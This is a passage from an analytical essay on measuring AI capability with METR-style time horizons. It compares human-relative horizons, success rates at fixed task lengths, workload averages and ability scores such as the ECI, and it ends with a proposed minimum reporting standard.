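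A two-minute change in the 80% horizon, from 29 minutes to 27, multiplies the result by more than a thousand. Even rounding the human slope matters. The post gives it as 0.39 per doubling in one place and 0.38 in another. If Opus 4.5's slope is 0.40 and both 50% horizons stay the same, the curves meet at about 240 billion minutes with a human slope of 0.38 and at 600 billion billion minutes with 0.39.

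The table also shows that getting better at short tasks can shorten the human-relative horizon. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 40 minutes instead of 27, it would be more dependable, yet its human-relative horizon would fall from millions of years to two months. One commenter suspected that the figure of millions of years came largely from surprisingly poor results on some short tasks. The author agreed that Opus 4.5 was somewhat worse on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, but said it was still better on them than METR's human participants.

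### Which side the model leads on

All three models have steeper success curves than people do, so each model succeeds more often than people on tasks shorter than the length where the two curves meet, and less often on longer tasks. If the slopes were equal, the curves would not meet, and whichever had the longer 50% horizon would have the higher success rate at every task length.

If the model's curve is flatter than people's, the model leads on all tasks longer than the meeting point. There is then no longest task on which the model is ahead, so the definition has no finite answer, but the formula still returns a number. For a model with a 289-minute horizon and a slope of 0.45, it returns one minute. This looks like a poor result, even though the model beats people on everything longer than a minute. The slopes therefore have to be checked before the number can be interpreted.

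The human-relative horizon is also hard to estimate for a model whose 50% horizon is close to people's. For a model with Opus 4.5's slope, a 50% horizon of 90 minutes gives a human-relative horizon of 17 minutes, while a 50% horizon of 110 minutes gives almost 18 hours.

### The case for a human standard

A fixed success rate can demand more of a model than people achieve. The human curve, extended to month-long tasks, gives about 3% success, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* sees no reason to require 50% or 80% before calling a model human-level. The 3% counts a month as 30 days of 24 hours. For 167 working hours, the curve gives 7%. If METR's scale continued to a month, the tasks might be long because they are hard, like proving a difficult theorem. Many people expect professionals to do far better than this, perhaps because they imagine a long project made up of routine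 steps.

The proposal also gives a reason to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. A 50% horizon becomes infinite only if the slope falls to zero, meaning that task length no longer affects success. A human-relative horizon becomes infinite once the model's slope falls to the human value, provided its 50% horizon is longer than people's. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary horizons to accelerate eventually too, because an AI that could do every task experts can do with at least a given success rate would have an infinite horizon at that rate. The post's author is less sure that this will happen at a fixed 50%, since people also succeed less than half the time on long tasks.

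For models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. The author also fitted a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and compared it with an exponential using Akaike weights, which divide support between competing curves and penalize extra parameters. The hyperbola had a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon and 0.45 for the 50% horizon. On the hyperbola, models would overtake people at every task length in September 2026.

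The author warns that these weights change a lot with the choice of models, and the comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Moss reached a similar conclusion about the limits of the evidence for ordinary horizons in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. A commenter also objected that a steadily falling slope would make the logarithm of the human-relative horizon, not the horizon itself, follow a hyperbola. The author had already suggested deriving a growth curve from the crossing formula instead.

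The author doesn't rely on the trend in slopes, for two reasons. Release date explains only about 30% of the variation in OpenAI models' slopes, compared with over 80% for time horizons. A company can also lengthen its model's horizon without flattening the curve, so it has little reason to improve the slope steadily. If the slope trend were extended anyway, models would catch up with people around 2029, about three years later than with the hyperbola.

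### What the human attempts can support

The post's author calls METR's human data weak but prefers them to a success rate with no known connection to human performance. Kwa and colleagues are more sceptical. They paid people for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours, but measured about an hour and a half. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, and say it isn't directly comparable with models' horizons.

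The post tests how much this matters by assuming that people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, with their success on one-minute tasks unchanged. The human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 then falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The predicted date for models overtaking people at every task length moves much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people succeed on 80% of the 16-hour tasks. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to the human data than any one model's horizon, but it still depends on the hyperbola.

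Failed attempts are hard to use because they affect both the recorded length of a task and the human success rate. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours and the others give up. METR records the task as two hours long, and the human success rate is 33%. If the other two had carried on and finished in eight hours each, METR would have recorded the task as five hours long, and the success rate would have been 100%.

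METR's choice of tasks and pass marks also shapes the human success curve. METR dropped short tasks that more than one person had failed, which raises the human success rate on short tasks. The pass mark on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so their success rate would be near 50% however skilled they were.

Even with better incentives, people's success would depend on how long they had. Someone with eight hours, for example, will rarely finish a 16-hour task. A commenter asked what a 50% chance of success on year-long tasks would mean for a hired person, and whether someone who failed would still fail after ten years. Answering those questions requires a human success curve with a stated time limit.

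The human curve also combines many people, while each model has its own curve. Ord pointed out that combining people of different ability could make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer than it does for any one person. This would happen if, for example, everyone had a slope of 0.87, the average for models, but half had a 50% horizon of 20 minutes and half had one of eight hours.

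| Human time | Weaker half | Stronger half | Average | METR's human curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 min | 69% | 97% | 83% | 80% |
| 98 min | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 h | 3% | 35% | 19% | 22% |

The average is close to METR's curve, although each person's success falls as steeply as a typical model's. Real differences between people may be smaller than this, but they could still partly explain why the curve is so flat. A model that matches the combined slope therefore may not match how any individual's success falls with task length. Fitting a separate curve for each person would help, but would need many more attempts per person.

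### How much the result depends on the fit

Other reasonable fits give Opus 4.5 a far shorter human-relative horizon. If we use Zhao's steeper curve for TH1.0 and keep METR's human curve, the two curves meet at 3.2 hours. Zhao's figures put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 10.6 hours, which also reverses the order of the two models.

The form of the curve matters just as much. If we keep the same 50% horizons but replace the logistic with Hamilton's Weibull curve, using shape parameters of 0.6 for Opus 4.5 and 0.37 for people, the two success curves cross at a task length of about 27 hours.

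The post's author advises against taking the 444 billion figure literally. On METR's original fits, Opus 4.5 succeeds more often than the people METR tested at every task length in the suite, with success rates of 33% and 22% on 16-hour tasks. This comparison is useful, subject to the doubts about the human data, and doesn't require extending either curve to tasks nobody has attempted.

Using people's own success curve as the standard removes the arbitrary choice of success rate, but the resulting horizon depends far more on the slope of the model's curve. If the slope for Opus 4.5 were 1% higher, its 50% horizon would by definition stay the same and its 80% horizon would be 2.4% longer, but its human-relative horizon would be less than a thirtieth as long.

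## Reporting success at fixed lengths, workload averages or ability scores

Every horizon discussed so far, including the human-relative one, is a task length, so a low slope can greatly magnify small errors. Reporting the success rate at a stated task length avoids this problem. If a model passes 50 of 100 unrelated two-hour tasks, the standard error is five percentage points regardless of the slope.

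### Success at fixed lengths

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates in this form, as estimates of how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

In October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Even without a fitted curve, this shows that the length of task they could handle at success rates of around 30% at least roughly doubled in seven months.

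It is harder to say at which length they improved more, because the answer depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gains are nearly equal, but the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and rose 2.7-fold on the longer ones. In log-odds, the gains are 1.8 and 2.2 per year, close to the 1.7 estimated earlier for METR's tasks and several times the 0.41 in the workplace survey.

The success rate within a length band can also change because the mix of tasks changes. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a band contained only monitoring and serving work,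 with those success rates, raising the share of monitoring from two-fifths to three-fifths would raise the band's success rate from 47% to 57% with no change in the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, which range from 69% for communication to 43% for research infrastructure.

The definition of success matters just as much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that in OpenAI's earlier data, up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

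Reporting success rates at fixed task lengths suits a user whose tasks are all about the same length, and it is the safest way to compare two models on one set of tasks. But it takes several numbers instead of one, and any chosen length eventually stops being useful as models improve. For example, 15-minute tasks can't distinguish two models that both pass 98% of them.

### A curve through two bands

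OpenAI's four figures are just enough to fit a logistic curve for each month if we treat each band as a single length, its geometric midpoint. The midpoints are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a factor of two apart, so the slope is the drop in log-odds between them divided by ln 2.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

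The 80% horizons are extrapolations, at about a tenth of the nearer band's midpoint. Rounding alone makes them unreliable. If each published rate could be off by half a percentage point, the 50% horizon grew between 2.2-fold and 3.3-fold, but the change in the 80% horizon could be anything from a fall of a quarter to 2.3-fold growth.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's monthly figures by task length and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to estimate that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from benchmark results are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam emphasizes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 forecast implied, and concludes that both are badly wrong about real work.

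Naam's figure of 16 minutes matches the two-band estimate partly by luck. Naam had raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. Without that adjustment the figure would be lower, so agents probably do worse on short tasks than the two-band curve predicts.

Like faulty benchmark tasks, impossible requests shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. With October's slope, if one task in ten is impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks by almost two-thirds and the 50% horizon by 29%. Human completion times also contribute to the gap. Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside OpenAI.

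The level of Naam's 80% horizon is therefore better evidence than its growth. The level shows that people shouldn't expect benchmark horizons to carry over to a company's own work. The claim that real work is falling further behind depends more on which threshold is used. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a horizon grows 3.1-fold in seven months, while the 50% horizon from the two-band curves grows 2.6-fold. Most of the shortfall appears only at 80%, and it comes from a flatter curve. A change in the tasks delegated could also flatten the curve.

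### Averages over a workload

Most users have tasks of many lengths. If they know what share of their tasks falls into each length band, they can calculate a model's average success rate by multiplying each share by the model's success rate in that band and adding the results. Like the band rates, this average doesn't require a fitted curve. For a workload split evenly between OpenAI's two bands, it rose from 18% in March to 40.5% in October.

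With a logistic curve, we can also calculate the average for lengths nobody has tested separately. If task lengths are spread evenly in log time from a to b, the average success rate is

1 − [ln(1 + (b/h)^β) − ln(1 + (a/h)^β)] / (β · ln(b/a))

"Evenly in log time" means there are as many tasks between 15 and 30 minutes long as between four and eight hours long. The table applies the formula to the two pairs of models whose curves cross, using TH1.0 figures for the first pair and corrected TH1.1 figures for the second.

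| Range of task lengths | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to 1 hour | 87% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| 1 minute to 16 hours | 73% | 71% | 81% | 81% |
| 1 second to 30 hours | 80% | 78% | 85% | 84% |
| 1 second to 10,000 hours | 56% | 53% | 61% | 57% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is better for the workload of short tasks, and Opus 4.5 is better for the workloads with a wider range of task lengths. The differences are small, and they shrink further with the TH1.1 figures, where both models score 91% on the first range and Opus 4.5 leads by 76% to 75% on the second. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the two would complete the same share of tasks from a minute to 16 hours long.

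That tie holds only if every task counts equally. If a 10-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task, the averages on the same range become 59% for Opus 4.6 and 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both kinds of average depend on the tasks and their weights as well as on the model. A support team that closes tickets might weight every ticket equally, while a company that pays for labour by the hour would care more about the average weighted by length.

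A user with access to both models can complete more tasks than with either one alone. If the fitted curves are right, sending tasks shorter than the crossing point, a little over two hours, to Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest to Opus 4.6 would raise the share completed from 81% to 84%. To do this, the user has to know roughly how long each task would take a person.

An average is the best single number for someone with a known, stable workload, but it is a poor number to publish without its weights. Other readers will have a different mix of tasks, and the average doesn't show whether the models fail on short tasks or long ones. It can also include tasks that nobody would give to a model. If a company keeps every task over eight hours for its staff, the models' success on those tasks shouldn't affect its choice.

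### Why the wide average depends only on the 50% horizon

When the range extends well past both ends of the success curve, the slope drops out of the formula. At the short end, (a/h)^β is close to zero, and so is its logarithmic term. At the long end, ln(1 + (b/h)^β) is close to β · ln(b/h). The average becomes

ln(h/a) / ln(b/a)

This happens because a logistic curve is symmetric around h in log time. A flatter curve loses some successes on tasks shorter than h and gains the same number on tasks longer than h. The area under the curve, measured from a, is therefore the same as if the model passed everything up to h and failed everything beyond it.

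This is the best argument for the 50% threshold, because no other threshold on a logistic curve has this property. For someone who cares equally about every doubling of task length, h ranks the models correctly even when their curves cross.

The formula also explains a pattern in METR's data. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on how to measure AI progress, reports that each doubling of the 50% horizon goes with a gain of about six percentage points on METR's task suite. A range from one second to 30 hours contains 16.7 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each one would add 1/16.7, or about six percentage points.

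For the strongest models, though, the tasks in METR's suite aren't long enough for the formula without slopes to be accurate. It predicts a gap of about six points between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over the suite's range, but the full formula gives only one, because much of Opus 4.6's advantage is on tasks longer than 30 hours. The range in the last row of the table is wide enough that the slopes no longer matter, but it extends to 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and few people have workloads with tasks that long.

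The right threshold also changes slightly if the curve isn't logistic. For Hamilton's Weibull curves, which include Ord's constant hazard as a special case, the length at which success is 57% gives the correct total area, whatever the shape parameter. That is close enough to 50% that the argument still holds.

### Ability scores

An ability score rates each model on an abstract scale rather than in hours. Among these scores, the Rasch abilities that Nguyen and Fithian get from a shared-slope fit are closest to METR's horizons. If ability is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, it equals β · ln h, where β is the shared slope and h is the model's horizon in minutes. Ability and log horizon then carry the same information, and with a slope of 0.87, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.60 to the ability score.

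A Rasch fit can also estimate every task's difficulty from the models' results, so it can use tasks nobody has timed, but the scores are then no longer linked to hours. Nguyen and Fithian compare METR's anchoring in hours to the Lexile Framework for reading, which also ties an abstract ability scale to something outside the test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers much more ground. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, so that it can compare models released too far apart for any one benchmark to separate them. The index assumes that

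score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_b · (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and s_b its slope. The fit estimates all three from the table of scores. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so models soon reach the top. A shallow benchmark separates models over a wider range.

The ECI equation assigns a slope to each benchmark but not to each model, much as two-parameter item response theory assigns slopes to test items. It therefore predicts that a model with a higher ECI will score higher on every benchmark. Neither ECI values nor Rasch abilities can show that one model is better than another at short tasks but worse at long ones, because both fits count that pattern as error around the predicted curve.

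Kinniment and colleagues describe the method behind another index, MCI, in an appendix to METR's November 2026 update. Anyone using MCI to compare two closely matched models should also check whether its slopes vary by model, by task or by neither.

A shared scale can also greatly shrink the gap between two models' horizons. On tasks spread evenly from one second to 30 hours, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro average 85.5% and 84.4% success. With these averages, a fit with a shared slope of 0.84 would put their 50% horizons only about 17% apart. The twofold gap in METR's figures therefore depends heavily on giving the models different slopes.

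*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) changed how Epoch calculates the ECI. The new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets Epoch compare two models directly. This is an advantage over METR's separate error bars, which can't show how strongly two models' errors are correlated.

The index lacks a unit that is easy to interpret. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150, only because it had changed the scale. Epoch's website helps by converting an ECI value into the expected score on each benchmark.

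Converting an ECI score into hours is riskier. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's estimate. At OpenAI's rate, the rule predicts 3.8-fold growth in the 80% horizon between March and October. The two-band curves gave 1.3-fold growth, or at most 2.3-fold after allowing for rounding in the published rates. The rule comes from METR's tasks, and there is no reason for it to hold on work where the success curve has a different slope.

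Ability scores are the best choice for ranking many models across subjects or over several years, especially when nobody knows how long the tasks take people. They are a poor choice for deciding which of two close models to use on half-hour tasks, because a single score per model can't show whether the ranking reverses at different task lengths.

### Whether capability has a scale at all

Lewis doubts that any of these numbers can show how much better one model is than another. That would require an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount of capability everywhere, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't reliably establish anything more.

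Treating time horizons as an interval scale gives odd results. Lewis lists 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update's gain of 426 minutes would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that exponential growth in horizons may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. On that view, the logarithm of the horizon is a better scale, and its growth looks much like the steadier rise of the ECI.

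The ECI has the same problem, because its logistic formula determines how large a gap in capability each gap in score represents. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores as well but space the models differently. Replacing the ECI values with ranks makes little difference overall, as Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between them.

A Rasch fit has a stronger claim to equal units, because a given gap in scores always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. But those units measure success on the test's questions, and Lewis sees no reason why doubling the odds on a set of mathematics questions should mean being twice as good at mathematics. Without the assumption about the curve's shape, the method would work for almost any benchmark, but the scores would only give a ranking.

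Lewis uses slopes to question whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, including the ECI, but not on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. Lewis points out that benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones and focus on the reasoning that newer models are good at. METR's suite combines very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may have a steeper curve. In both cases, progress could appear to speed up as models move on to the steeper tests. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope, so it should correct for this, but only if all benchmarks share the same logistic shape.

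Epoch explains WeirdML differently. Models take that test without outside tools, a setup that companies haven't focused on in recent training, and only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models. Epoch also accepts that the acceleration may be limited to subjects such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Lewis calls the evidence for the alternative far from conclusive. But because the alternative is possible, agreement between horizons and the ECI is weaker confirmation than it looks.

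The same idea applies to slopes in METR's data. If the short and long task sets have different slopes, each model's single β is a compromise that depends on where the model fails, so two models could get different slopes without differing in any general way. Lewis thinks this compromise explains why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when Barry counted all its short-task failures as successes. Fitting the two sets separately would test this, although the short set covers only tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which strong models nearly always pass.

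Lewis prefers concrete measures tied to a particular question, and considers economic ones the least bad for AI as a whole. This argument matters for claims such as "twice as capable" or "progress is accelerating", which need equal units. It matters less for choosing between two models. A buyer needs to know which model will complete more of the work, and can learn that from success rates on similar work without any scale of capability.

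### A minimum report

None of these alternatives replaces the horizon for every reader, but reporting a few additions with it would let readers work out most of them themselves. METR already publishes its raw data and analysis code, so for the models it has tested, this would mainly require calculation.

- **The 50% horizon h and the slope β**, with the task suite, the date of the analysis, the base of logarithm, and whether the slope is shared. With these, a reader can calculate any other q-horizon or workload average.
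- **Their joint uncertainty**, meaning the standard errors of ln h and 1/β and the correlation between them. Separate intervals aren't enough, as the calculation below shows.
- **Observed success rates by length band**, with the number of tasks and task families in each band and the share of tasks with measured human times. These show whether the fitted curve matches the results.
- **The crossing point for any close pair**, as a task length and a success rate, together with how often the ranking reverses when the analyst resamples the tasks for both models at once. A crossing that disappears under a shared slope needs a note saying so.

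The correlation matters because an error in the slope can either add to an error in the horizon or partly cancel it. For a success rate q, let c = ln((1−q)/q), which is −1.39 at 80%. The variance of the log q-horizon is approximately

Var(ln h) + c² · Var(1/β) + 2c · Cov(ln h, 1/β)

Suppose ln h has a standard error of 0.35 and 1/β has one of 0.15. If their correlation is 0.6, the 95% interval for the 80% horizon extends by a factor of 1.7 in each direction. If it is −0.6, the factor is 2.7. The correlation is likely to be positive for strong models, because flattening their curves tends to lengthen their 50% horizons. Their 80% horizons may therefore have less sampling error than their 50% horizons, which readers can't tell from an interval for h alone.
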